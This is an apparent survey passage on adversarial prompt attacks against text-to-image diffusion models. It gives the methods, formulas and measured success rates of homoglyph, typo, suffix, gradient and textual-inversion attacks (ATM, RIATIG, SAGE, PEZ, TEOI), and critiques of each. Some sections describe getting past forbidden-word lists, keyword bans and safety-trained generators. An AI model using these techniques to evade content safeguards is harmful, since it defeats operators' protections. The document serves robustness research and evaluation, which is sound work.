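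Users gain little by swapping letters in their own prompts. A more likely attacker supplies a prompt tool or browser extension that swaps them unnoticed. A service could detect mixed scripts or convert the letters back, but a strict rule would stop people from writing names in their own alphabet. Struppek and colleagues instead retrained the encoder for 500 steps so that prompts with any of five homoglyphs got the same embedding as their Latin versions. This removed nearly all the measured bias. The images were about as realistic as before, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID, a measure of how far a set of images is from real photographs) of 17.22, compared with 17.05 before retraining. The repair covers only those five characters.

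### Typing, visual and phonetic errors

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied mistakes people might make in prompts. Their example prompt is "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky". A typing error turns "red" into "rde", a visual error turns "on" into "0n" with a zero, and a phonetic error turns "red" into "read".

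The attacker in this study sees only the generated images. Because a different seed also changes the image, comparing one picture with another would confuse the effect of the error with chance. Gao and colleagues therefore compared distributions. For an original prompt $c$, they looked for an altered prompt $c'$ that solves

$$\max_{c'}\;\mathcal{D}\bigl(p(x\mid c')\,\|\,p(x\mid c)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(c,c')\le\epsilon$$

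Here $p(x\mid c)$ is the distribution of images for a prompt, $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to the text. Nobody can write out $p(x\mid c)$ for a diffusion model, so the researchers estimated $\mathcal{D}$ from samples. Of the four estimates they tried, two worked best. The first, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,\bar x_j)+C$$

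where $x_i$ are images from the altered prompt, $\bar x_j$ are images from the original, $\kappa$ is the cosine similarity of their features and $C$ does not depend on $c'$. The value is high when the new images resemble one another but not the old ones. The second estimate scores every image by its CLIP similarity to the original prompt and applies a t-test to the two groups of scores.

The search first deletes each word in turn to see which deletion changes the images most. It then tries five random errors in the most influential word, keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word. It stops when $\mathcal{D}$ passes a threshold or it reaches the step limit. The table gives results for the t-test version on Stable Diffusion, as ranges across four collections of 100 prompts each.

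| Type of error | Average character edits | Average queries | Success according to human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 2.1–3.0 | 14.8–21.2 | 77–84% |
| Visual | 1.8–2.4 | 15.1–20.5 | 77–85% |
| Phonetic | 5.0–5.9 | 16.2–19.9 | 76–86% |

Three people rated how well the original image and the new one fitted the original prompt. An attack counted as a success if the new image's rating was more than one point lower. Gao and colleagues left out cases where it was more than one point higher, which raises the success rate slightly. When the search used the maximum mean discrepancy, it needed fewer edits and succeeded 70% to 84% of the time.

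A query here means generating a set of images from one text. If the search used 15 images per text, as the evaluation typically did, 20 queries would take 300 images. The researchers also report fewer than ten "true" queries, but that count leaves out the queries that rank the words, which an attacker also has to run.

Some of the permitted errors cannot affect Stable Diffusion 1. For example, one sample phonetic error writes "sky" in capitals, which CLIP's tokeniser converts to lower case. Random errors did much less harm than those chosen by the guided search. On one set of captions, even random errors in every word lowered the similarity between image and prompt less than the chosen errors did. The human judges rated only the chosen errors, so their ratings do not measure how often ordinary typos cause failures.

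### Choosing five characters with a text encoder

When an attacker may add any tokens, the search needs a measure of which failed candidates came closer to succeeding, because there are too many sequences to test them all. CLIP's published tokeniser has 49,408 entries, so five free tokens allow $49{,}408^5\approx 2.9\times10^{23}$ sequences. Testing a million of them per second would take about nine billion years. Even five typed characters, drawn from the 95 on a standard English keyboard, allow 7.7 billion combinations, which would take about 245 years to test at one image per second.

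Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, took that signal from the text encoder alone. Their attack appends five characters to a prompt $x$ and looks for the altered prompt $x'$ whose embedding is least similar to the original:

$$\min_{x'}\;\cos\bigl(\tau_\theta(x),\tau_\theta(x')\bigr)$$

where $\tau_\theta$ is the text encoder. The search generates no images. Zhang and colleagues class it as a white-box attack, but the only component the attacker needs is the public encoder. Zhuang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack that needed 10,000 queries to the generator for each prompt.

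The attack was tested with three search methods. The greedy method picks the five characters that each lower the similarity most. The gradient method treats the choice of token as a continuous problem. The genetic method keeps a population of 20 suffixes and varies them over 50 generations, for a total of about 1,000 candidates. The table shows average CLIP scores for 20 prompts, with ten images each, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

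| Suffix | Score when any change counts | Score when the aim is to remove one object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Random | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| Gradient | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Random characters barely lowered the CLIP score, while the genetic search lowered it twelve times as much. The size of that drop warrants some caution because CLIP both guided the search and scored the images, but the paper's sample images also change visibly.

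One suffix consists of the letter E, a dollar sign, a 9, a backslash and an apostrophe. Added to "A black bicycle against a brick wall", it produced images of something like a robot. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that "wall" and "E" had combined into the title of the film *WALL-E*. The full suffix lowered the score from 0.293 to 0.217, but adding a plain "E" or "WALLE" instead left it almost unchanged, at 0.297 and 0.291 respectively. The film may explain the robot, but it doesn't explain why only the full suffix lowered the score substantially.

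To remove the bicycle and keep the wall, the attack has to know which numbers in the embedding represent the bicycle. The researchers asked ChatGPT for $n=10$ simple scenes that all end with the same object. They computed each sentence's embedding with and without the object and took the difference $d_i$. A position $j$ in the embedding counts as a steerable key dimension if the differences nearly always have the same sign there:

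$$I_j=1\quad\text{if}\quad\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}(d_{i,j})\Bigr|>\epsilon n,\qquad\text{otherwise } I_j=0$$

With $\epsilon=0.9$ and ten sentences, all ten signs must agree. If the signs were random and independent, that would happen in about one position in 512. The attack then minimises the same cosine similarity over the selected positions only:

$$\min_{x'}\;\cos\bigl(\tau_\theta(x)\odot I,\;\tau_\theta(x')\odot I\bigr)$$

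where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors position by position. Zhuang and colleagues call this a targeted attack, but it only removes a chosen object. An attacker who wants a butterfly in place of a bird can use it to get rid of the bird, and has no control over what appears instead.

Gao and colleagues argue that attacking only the text encoder misses part of the generator's weakness. They compared a search that changed only the text embedding with one that changed the images while keeping the text embedding similar. For typing errors in one set of prompts, image similarity fell by 0.21 points for each point of text similarity lost in the first search, and by 0.46 in the second. One sentence in their paper reverses this order, contradicting the paper's own figures. The steeper fall in the second search is expected, because that search selects for large image changes relative to text changes.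 Their measure of text similarity also uses only CLIP's single vector for the prompt, so it can miss changes in the rest of the encoder's output.

Later attacks and defences have also focused on the encoder. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) uses the same objective with a different search. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tests encoders trained to resist small edits. Like Zhuang and colleagues, it attacks only the encoder, with a limit on the number of edited characters. When one or more characters were edited, images from SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, matched the original caption significantly better with the new encoders than with the standard ones.

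### Learning which words to change

An attacker with full access to the generator can use gradients that run from the finished image back to the prompt. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM). ATM keeps the name of the object in the prompt but replaces or adds other words until a CLIP classifier no longer recognises that object in the image.

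Because words are discrete, ATM gives every word $i$ in the vocabulary a score $\omega_{k,i}$ for each position $k$ and converts the scores into smoothly varying weights with a function called the Gumbel-softmax:

$$w_{k,i}=\frac{\exp\bigl((\omega_{k,i}+g_{k,i})/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j\exp\bigl((\omega_{k,j}+g_{k,j})/\tau\bigr)}$$

The generator receives the weighted average of the word vectors. The random numbers $g_{k,i}$ make the search try different words, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread across them. Suppose only "old" and "tall" are available, with scores of 2 and 1, and the random numbers are zero. At $\tau=1$ the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At $\tau=0.1$ "old" has a weight of more than 0.9999, so the average is almost exactly the vector for "old".

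In each round, ATM generates an image, checks the classifier's scores and adjusts $\omega$ to lower the score of the correct class $y$ relative to its strongest rival. The loss is $\max(0,\,h_y-\max_{i\neq y}h_i+\kappa)$, where $h_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $\kappa$ is the rival's target lead. Two further terms favour fluency and similarity in meaning to the original prompt. After 100 rounds, ATM draws 100 candidate prompts from the learned weights and keeps those whose images fool the classifier. It therefore generates 200 images per original prompt and computes gradients for half of them.

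Du and colleagues tested ATM on 1,000 object classes and reported success for 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones. Random changes succeeded 79.2% of the time on the same short prompts and 41.4% of the time on long ones, so ATM's advantage over random changes was much larger for long prompts.

Even that comparison is uneven, because ATM changed the long prompts more, leaving them with a similarity to the originals of 0.84, compared with 0.94 for the random changes. A shorter search of 50 rounds is a fairer test. ATM then succeeded 68.7% of the time with a similarity of 0.97, so it beat random changes while altering the prompts less. When the researchers dropped the terms for fluency and meaning, the success rate rose to 91.3% but the similarity fell to 0.37.

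The paper gives no failure rate for unaltered prompts. Stable Diffusion does not always draw a recognisable example of each of 1,000 classes, and any wrong classification counts as a success, so some of the successes may have occurred without the attack. Du's 2024 master's thesis, *Gradient-based Automatic Attack of Text-to-Image Model*, repeats the two rates, but it reports the same research and is not an independent replication. The thesis abstract omits the paper's claim that the attack does not harm image quality. The paper's FID for long prompts rose from 17.95 to 29.65, although pictures of the wrong objects would raise it even if they looked good.

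Du and colleagues found four patterns in the successful prompts:

- Some objects take shape faster than others during denoising. When "peafowl" replaced "peak" in a prompt about a mountain, the bird took over the picture and the mountain vanished. The researchers measured how quickly images of many classes approached their final form and found large differences, but they do not report how often the faster of two objects wins.
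- Objects with similar outlines can merge. "A silver salmon and a feather" gave a feather in the shape of a salmon. As a check, the researchers began an image with the salmon prompt and switched to the feather prompt after a few steps, which gave nearly the same result. Switching to "magician" did not produce a fish-shaped magician.
- An added word can select another meaning. "A photo of a bat" produced the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" produced sports equipment.
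- The position of a word matters. In a description of clogs, a new noun replaced the clogs in the picture when it took the place of "footwear", near the start, but not when it took the place of "Dutch", near the end.

The one-way flow of information in CLIP's encoder may explain part of the last pattern, but not all of it, since Du and colleagues found the opposite order for other objects. They also show images from DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, another commercial generator, as evidence that the prompts transfer, but they report no success rate for either.

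### A genetic search for a chosen image

The attacks so far make an image wrong without choosing the replacement. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RIATIG*, searched for prompts that produce a chosen image even though the text appears to be about something else. For a target image $y_t$ and its usual description $x_t$, the search looks for a prompt $x^*$ that solves

$$\max_{x^*}\;S_i\bigl(G(x^*),y_t\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_t(x^*,x_t)>\eta$$

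where $G$ is the generator, $S_i$ is the similarity of two images according to CLIP, and $D_t$ is the distance between two texts. The search starts with 300 variants of an unrelated sentence and generates an image from each. The prompts whose images come closest to the target become parents of the next 50, which combine parts of two sentences and receive new changes. Those changes include misspellings, look-alike characters and words with related meanings. A language model rejects substitutes that do not fit the sentence.

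To judge success, a separate model ranked 100 captions by how well they fitted the generated image. One caption described the target and the other 99 were random. The table shows how many of the ten prompts for each generator produced an image for which the target caption ranked first or in the top three.

| Generator | Access | First | First three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | White-box | 8 | 9 |
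| DM-GAN | White-box | 8 | 10 |
| DF-GAN | White-box | 9 | 10 |
| DALL-E mini | Black-box | 9 | 10 |
| DALL-E 2 | Transfer from a public imitation | 10 | 10 |
| Imagen | Black-box, on a public imitation | 10 | 10 |

The first three generators use an older design than diffusion. The researchers had no access to Google's own Imagen, a diffusion model, so they attacked an unofficial version. Ten prompts is also a very small sample, since an attack that works 75% of the time would still succeed on all ten in about 6% of such tests. In a larger trial of 50 prompts, the right caption ranked first 42 times on DF-GAN and 45 times on DALL-E mini.

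Liu and colleagues also tested the 2022 methods on ten prompts each. The right caption ranked first for eight of the macaronic prompts on DALL-E mini and nine on DALL-E 2, compared with three and four of the prompts that used lettering copied from images. The genetic search was therefore only slightly more successful than macaronic words. Its greater advantage was more natural text, with a perplexity of 872 on DALL-E 2 compared with 4,931 for macaronic words.

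An ablation gives more evidence that a search needs guidance at the level of words as well as images. When Liu and colleagues replaced their mutations with random insertions, swaps and deletions, successes on DALL-E mini fell from nine in ten to none, even though the search still selected the best images.

The claim that these prompts look unrelated to their pictures is weaker. Most people will recognise "clock" in the prompt "a colck is flying in the blue phoebe". The distance $D_t$ comes from a text encoder, which can place "colck" far from "clock" because the misspelling produces different tokens. The writing assistant Grammarly also flagged 80% of the prompts the researchers tested.

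*Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) reports a later comparison in which each attack had to make the generator produce a specified object. ATM and RIATIG did only marginally better than unaltered prompts. The test puts ATM at a disadvantage because ATM was not designed for targeted attacks, and the paper also proposes a competing method. Still, the results cast doubt on whether RIATIG's near-perfect scores hold under other conditions.

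### Accidental errors and chosen ones

A typist doesn't choose errors for their effect, but an attacker can try many and keep the worst. Suppose 2% of the possible misspellings in "a bird on a branch" spoil the picture. A typist who makes one error will get a bad result about one time in 50. An attacker who tests 200 random misspellings will find at least one that spoils the picture with a probability of $1-0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. *ProTIP* (2024) measures the typist's risk by applying random character errors and estimating the probability of failure. ATM and the query-free attack measure a risk closer to the worst case.

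*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) gives generators a robustness score for altered prompts, based on the CLIP score before and after the change:

$$\text{Robustness Score}=\Bigl(1-\frac{|\text{CLIPScore}_{\text{original}}-\text{CLIPScore}_{\text{perturbed}}|}{\text{CLIPScore}_{\text{original}}}\Bigr)\times100\%$$

The accompanying text describes a higher score as greater sensitivity, but under the formula a score of 100% means no change. The assessment found only slight instability overall.

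The formula separates random changes from chosen ones quite well when applied to the averages from the earlier experiments. Zhuang and colleagues' random suffixes would score about 98%, and the suffixes chosen by their genetic algorithm 73%. But a generator can look fairly robust while most of its pictures are wrong, because CLIP scores vary within a narrow range and do not fall to zero when an image doesn't match its prompt. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, chosen typing errors lowered the average CLIP score from 27.61 to 23.21, which gives a robustness score of 84%. Human judges counted 84% of those same attacks as successful.

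The CLIP score has other faults. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that it ranked two generators inconsistently when the seeds changed, even with 1,000 prompts. Slight changes to an image moved the score by 0.74 on average and by as much as 7.30, which is more than the drop in Gao and colleagues' test if both use the same scale. The evidence therefore suggests that ordinary spelling mistakes have a modest effect on average, but it is not enough to establish a precise failure rate.

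### When the altered prompt is itself ambiguous

Changing one letter turns "a bird on a branch" into "a bard on a branch". An image of a poet on a branch would then be correct, but a study that compares it with the original prompt would count it as a successful attack. Edit distance does not distinguish this change from a harmless typo such as "birrd". Gao and colleagues' example of "red" and "read" has the same problem, and their judges compared every image with the original text.

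Several of ATM's successes are open to this objection. Most people who read "a bat and a ball" would also think of sport, so a sporting image is reasonable. The prompt "a photo of a zebra and a giraffe" names two animals, and a classifier limited to one label may output "giraffe" even if both are there. The fish-shaped feather is a clearer fault, because people would not ordinarily read "a silver salmon and a feather" as describing one. A fairer test would show people the image with only the altered prompt and ask whether the two match.

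It is harder to decide whether the effect of homoglyphs is a fault, because a person reading the prompt cannot see the change, and the answer depends on who made it. Struppek and colleagues treat the effect as a security weakness but also suggest that it could be useful. Generators favour Western, especially American, scenes by default, and a user who adds a Greek letter may want a Greek city.

Correcting every spelling error in a prompt would not solve the problem either, because users sometimes want the error to appear in the image. A generator should draw a butterfly for "buterfly" but keep the misspelling when the user wants that word on a sign. *Imag-Eval* (2026) tests how well recent generators reproduce lettering that contains deliberate misspellings. In 30% of the failures it examined, the image contained different misspellings from the ones requested.

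Pairs of prompts that differ in grammar but not in logic, such as "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat", avoid most of this ambiguity. *MetaLogic* (2025) compared images from such pairs on DALL-E 3 and Flux.dev, two later generators, and found mismatches in 54% of cases where only the order had changed. The rate was 86% for pairs that distribute one term over others, as when "a bird with a leaf or a berry" becomes "a bird with a leaf or a bird with a berry". Some mismatches may come from one poor image rather than the rewording, but missing and duplicated objects were common, and these are errors under any reading of either prompt.

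## 2022 to 2025: attacks computed in the embedding space

ATM had to turn words into weighted averages before it could use gradients on them. An attacker who changes the vectors directly can skip that step. If a token's vector $v$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, a loss $L$ changes by roughly the gradient times $\delta$:

$$L(v+\delta)\approx L(v)+\nabla L(v)\cdot\delta$$

One gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the 768 numbers in the vector, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. The gradient's approximation of the loss gets worse as the change $\delta$ grows, and replacing one token with another is a large change. To find the best token for one position, an attacker must test up to 49,408 candidates or rely on an estimate that is accurate only for small changes.

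### Learning a word from a few pictures

The usual way to optimise such a vector began as a tool for artists. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion so that people could put a particular object, such as their own cat, into new pictures. The user supplies three to five photographs and chooses a placeholder $S_*$, which then works like a word. The method gives the placeholder its own vector $v$ and looks for the value that best explains the photographs:

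$$v_*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Bigl[\bigl\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,c_\theta(y))\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

This is the loss that trained the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ in a latent $z_t$ at time step $t$. The rest of the formula reads as follows:

- $x$ is one of the photographs, which supplies the latent.
- $y$ is a sentence that contains the placeholder, such as "A photo of $S_*$", drawn at random from a list of neutral templates.
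- $c_\theta(y)$ is the text encoder's output for that sentence. The vector $v$ enters the formula here, because the encoder reads it wherever the placeholder stands.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs, sentences, noise and time steps, and $\arg\min$ picks the $v$ that makes this average smallest.

The search changes only $v$ and leaves the denoiser and encoder fixed. In each step, the denoiser runs once per photograph on a noisy latent, so the search never has to generate a complete image.

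Gal and colleagues started from the vector of a rough description, such as "cat", and optimized it for 5,000 steps. They also asked people to describe each object in up to 12 words or up to 30, so that an artist could recreate it. The generator captured the object better from the learned vector than from these captions.

Vectors close to those of real words were easy to use in new scenes but lost details of the object. Vectors far from real words reproduced the photographs better, but the pictures followed the rest of the sentence much less, which is a nuisance for artists but useful to attackers.

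### Aiming the same loss at a wrong picture

The formula doesn't require the photographs to match the placeholder's name. Someone could train a vector on photographs of butterflies and call it "my-songbird", and the prompt "a photo of my-songbird on a branch" would produce a butterfly. A harder version keeps the word "bird" in the sentence, before the learned vector. If every training sentence reads "a photo of a bird $S_*$" and every photograph shows a butterfly, the search can lower the loss only by finding a vector that outweighs "bird".

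The loss can come from sources other than the denoiser. Among attacks on generators with built-in safeguards, Zhang and colleagues find some that use a classifier's probabilities, some that use similarity in CLIP's space, and some that reconstruct the latent of a target picture, much as textual inversion does. Several of these attacks aim to recover erased concepts. The choice of loss matters because a generator organises text and images differently. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024) visualised both feature spaces and found that prompts are scattered chaotically in the text space but cluster by subject in the image space. Its attack therefore uses both text and image features.

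### SAGE: searching vectors and starting noise

Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, built a system called SAGE that looks for failures in three kinds of input: learned vectors, the noise from which an image starts, and ordinary text. For vectors, it adds one to the prompt "A photo of a [object]" and changes it until classifiers no longer find the object in the picture. With $G$ for the generator, $z$ for the starting noise and $\tau$ for the added vector, each step is

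$$\tau\leftarrow\tau+r\,\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_\tau\mathcal{L}\bigr),\qquad\mathcal{L}=-D\bigl(G(z,\tau)\bigr)$$

$D$ is the sum of the probabilities that several classifiers assign to the object. The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, $\alpha$ is a step size of 0.001, and $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that helps keep the search from getting stuck. Because $\mathcal{L}$ is minus $D$, increasing $\mathcal{L}$ makes the object less likely to appear. The paper's appendix gives $D$ the opposite sign, which would make the object more likely under the same update, so the main text is presumably right. To make the generator produce a chosen wrong object, SAGE adds terms that reward images that the classifiers recognize as the target and that have high CLIP similarity to "A photo of a [target]".

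A search like this can fool the classifiers without making the generator fail. Liu and colleagues found this in most high-loss images, so they added a classifier trained only on outlines. In 40 trials, the share of failures that people confirmed rose from 32.5% to 77.5%.

The main experiments used 20 common objects, including birds and butterflies, and 512 runs of each search. The table shows how often the search succeeded according to human judges.

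| Generator | Added vector | Starting noise | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 87.5% | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepFloyd | 84.2% | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| GLIDE | 88.0% | 88.9% | 70.7% |

The figures understate the advantage of vectors over text because a vector counted as a success only if more than 80% of 100 new images failed, while a text prompt counted if more than 10% did. Random vectors never succeeded on the two generators where the researchers tried them.

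DeepFloyd reads prompts with T5-XXL, a large language model, instead of CLIP. T5-XXL helped with ordinary text. When a prompt depended on the relation between a noun and a verb, as in "a cat drawing a flower", 90.4% of Stable Diffusion's images failed, compared with 26.5% of DeepFloyd's. But T5-XXL gave almost no protection against an added vector, probably because such a vector doesn't have to resemble anything the encoder produces from text.

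Some vectors overwrote the prompt. Appending one of them to "A photo of a cat" always produced a car, whereas adding the word "car" usually produced a cat and a car. Other vectors replaced the subject of many different prompts with the same object, but Liu and colleagues give only examples of this and don't report how often it happened. Their claim that the vectors barely affect CLIP similarity is doubtful. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average similarity between a prompt with the vector and the same prompt without it was 0.698, where identical prompts score 1. Without a figure for adding a harmless word, it is unclear whether 0.698 is high. The car example supports the narrower claim that the altered prompt was still more similar to "A photo of a cat" (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546).

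Starting noise is harder to attack because the gradient fades as it passes back through the many denoising steps, so SAGE adds a temporary shortcut from the starting noise to a later step. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, an ordinary gradient attack fooled the classifiers in 64.3% of runs, but people confirmed only 12.5%, and three quarters of the noise samples it found were unlikely to occur by chance. Of SAGE's samples, 12.7% were that unlikely. Some of SAGE's samples produced distorted images, and others produced a plausible background without the object.

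A user who can only choose a seed cannot submit computed noise, but random noise can also cause failures. For five fragile objects selected with SAGE, including umbrellas and basketballs, random noise failed 2.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% on version 1.5 and 50.5% on GLIDE. At 2.7%, someone trying seeds without computing gradients would find a failure after about 37 attempts on average.

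SAGE also uses vectors to find readable text. A language model proposes at least 100 possible next words. SAGE then uses gradients to optimise a free vector, keeping it near one of the proposals, and adds the closest word to the prompt. It repeats this for up to ten words. The comparison method generated an image for every proposal and kept the word whose image a classifier scored lowest, which required about as many images as SAGE. It succeeded 6.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 59.8% for SAGE. SAGE's better set of classifiers may explain some of the gap, but the gap is so wide that the gradient very probably helps too.

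For one prompt found this way, "A photo of a cat fighting fish", 97% of the images contained no cat. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew a fighting fish, which is a real kind of fish, so the prompt is at least partly ambiguous. "A photo of a cat chasing dogs" is clearer, and 66% of its images failed.

### PEZ: gradients for vectors, tokens for output

An attacker with only a text box needs tokens. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, designed an algorithm called PEZ that uses gradients and still ends with text. Its main purpose is to find a prompt for a given picture $x$. The loss is $1-S(f(P),g(x))$, where $P$ is the sequence of token vectors, $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's text and image encoders, and $S$ is cosine similarity. Like the query-free suffix attack, the search never runs the image generator. It works as follows:

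1. Start with a few vectors $P$ copied from real tokens. The main tests used eight.
2. Find the nearest token to each vector. The vectors of these tokens form the projected prompt $P'$.
3. Compute the loss at $P'$ and its gradient there.
4. Subtract the gradient, multiplied by a learning rate, from $P$ and not from $P'$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then project $P$ once more and write out the tokens.

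The program therefore measures the effect of real tokens but accumulates the corrections in vectors that can lie between them.

A vocabulary of two tokens shows why this helps. Suppose their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss is the squared distance from an optimum at (0.6, 0.7). A free vector can reach the optimum, where the loss is zero. The nearest token is (0, 1), which is 0.67 away, compared with 0.81 for (1, 0). Using that token raises the loss to 0.45, so part of the effect is lost.

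If PEZ starts at (0, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient at that token is (−1.2, 0.6) and $P$ moves to (0.12, 0.94). The nearest token is still (0, 1), so the next move is the same. After six steps $P$ is at (0.72, 0.64), which is closer to (1, 0). The gradient at that token moves $P$ to (0.64, 0.78), where the nearest token is (0, 1) again. $P$ never settles, and a run that ended after the sixth step would return the worse token. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) avoids this problem in its tests of PEZ by returning the best prompt found during the run.

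Earlier methods also projected after every step but discarded the vector between the tokens. In the example, they would move from (0, 1) to (0.12, 0.94), return to (0, 1) and repeat forever. A larger learning rate would break the loop, but Wen and colleagues found that the right rate for such methods varied widely between models.

An attack could also optimise freely and project only at the end. That would work in the example only because the nearest token is also the better one. If an error in the first coordinate counted four times as much, projection at the end would still choose (0, 1), with a loss of 1.53, although (1, 0) would have a loss of 1.13. PEZ would try (1, 0) after two steps and measure its loss.

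Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on 100 pictures from each of four collections. They generated new images from the recovered prompts with Stable Diffusion 2, then compared them with the originals using a larger CLIP model that they had not used in the search. The table gives the average similarity for two of the collections.

| Method | Tokens | Web images (LAION) | Everyday photographs (MS COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
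| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 |
| Projection at every step, better of two methods | 8 | 0.689 | 0.671 |
| CLIP Interrogator, a captioning tool | About 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 |
| Free vectors | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 |

PEZ performs only slightly better than the older projection methods. Its practical advantage is that it fits a lot into eight tokens, although the resulting prompt mixes real words, gibberish and sometimes emoji.

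PEZ can also take a text as its target. Given the embedding of "a butterfly on a branch", it searches for other tokens with a similar embedding, which form an embedding-guided prompt. Wen and colleagues used this to shorten long prompts, sometimes to three or four tokens. They also showed that PEZ could make Midjourney reproduce an image despite a ban on a keyword for it, but they gave only examples, with no success rate. PEZ is still a standard point of comparison, and *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a version adapted to image classification.

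### What is lost in the conversion to tokens

In the two-token example, conversion can only make the result worse. But in the table above, free vectors did much worse than real tokens, even though they could take any value a token could. Wen and colleagues conclude that such vectors transfer poorly, even from CLIP to a generator with the same text encoder. A likely reason is that the search used CLIP's single vector for the whole prompt, while the generator uses the full sequence. Free vectors can therefore raise the similarity score without improving the picture, which is harder to do with real tokens. Similarly, longer prompts kept improving the score during the search, but the pictures were best at about 16 tokens.

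The performance lost by using real tokens is easier to see when the search and the test use the same model. Wen and colleagues measured this loss with the language model GPT-2 Large. With ten free vectors, the model correctly classified 93.4% of film reviews by sentiment, compared with 88.1% with ten tokens found by PEZ. For the topics of news articles, the figures were 92.8% and 77.1%. These are language tasks, so the size of the gap may differ for images.

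*EDITOR* (2025), a method for recovering prompts from pictures, reports a much larger loss. Projection to the nearest tokens gave a cosine similarity to the target embedding of 0.167, while a trained network that translates embeddings into text reached 0.737. The comparison favours the network, which is part of *EDITOR*'s own method, because the target is the output of the text encoder. Each vector in that output already contains information about its neighbours, which no token in the vocabulary does.

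Several attacks reduce the problem by projecting onto real tokens during the search. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* computes its loss from the nearest real tokens, as PEZ does, and claims that this eliminates the conversion error. This is true in the sense that the search has already measured the effect of the final conversion, but the tokens may still work less well than a free vector would.

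Writing the tokens out as text can introduce a further error. Suppose a search picks the piece "butter" followed by the piece "fly". Together they form "butterfly", and a tokeniser with a single token for the whole word will use it instead. The generator then receives a sequence that the search never tested. An attacker can check for this by tokenising the finished text again and recomputing the loss. Neither Wen and colleagues' paper nor the paper on the attack described next measures how often this happens.

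### TEOI: from a target picture to a prompt

Du, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion*, combine textual inversion with converting the result back to text. (They are not the group behind ATM.) Their white-box attack, TEOI, starts from a target picture and looks for a prompt that reproduces it, appears to describe something else, and contains no word from a list of forbidden words. TEOI has two versions.

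The version for Stable Diffusion uses the textual inversion loss with the target picture in place of the photographs. It keeps some words of the prompt fixed, so part of the text stays readable, and projects the other vectors to tokens. Du and colleagues tested it on three generators with four word lists. One test set came from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the fixed words deliberately contradicted some feature of each picture. The table gives averages over the four lists and includes an earlier attack, MMA-Diffusion, for comparison.

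| Generator | TEOI, one image | TEOI, at least one of four | MMA, one image | MMA, at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 62% | 81% | 45% | 66% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 57% | 76% | 40% | 60% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 55% | 74% | 40% | 58% |

Across the three generators, TEOI succeeded 58% of the time with one image per prompt. If every prompt had the same chance of success, at least one of four images would succeed 97% of the time. The observed rate was 77%, so some prompts must work on most attempts and others on hardly any. An attacker can therefore predict a prompt's success much better from a few tests of it than from the average.

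An attack counts as a success if the image is similar enough to the target and the prompt contains no listed word. This definition is generous because the prompt doesn't have to be misleading. For a photograph of a dog, the prompt "a dog" would qualify if the picture came out similar enough. The fixed words contradict the target, but the words that the search adds may describe it accurately. The figures therefore measure how well TEOI reproduces a picture, and are weaker evidence of how well the text hides it.

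The comparison with MMA-Diffusion is also uneven. Du and colleagues scored the methods by similarity to a target picture, which TEOI optimized for directly. MMA-Diffusion needs a target text, so they gave it an automatic caption of each picture.

When the target was an image that operators forbid, TEOI succeeded at least once in four tries an average of 66% of the time. The rate was 13% to 16% on a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, depending on the word list, compared with 59% to 76% on the ordinary version.

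The other version of TEOI attacks StyleCLIP, an image editor built on an older type of generator. StyleCLIP uses CLIP's single vector for the whole text, so TEOI optimises that vector, and a trained inverter network writes a sentence to match it. TEOI also makes small changes to the picture being edited. On average, at least one of four attempts succeeded in 83% of cases, but the changes to the picture contribute to that figure.

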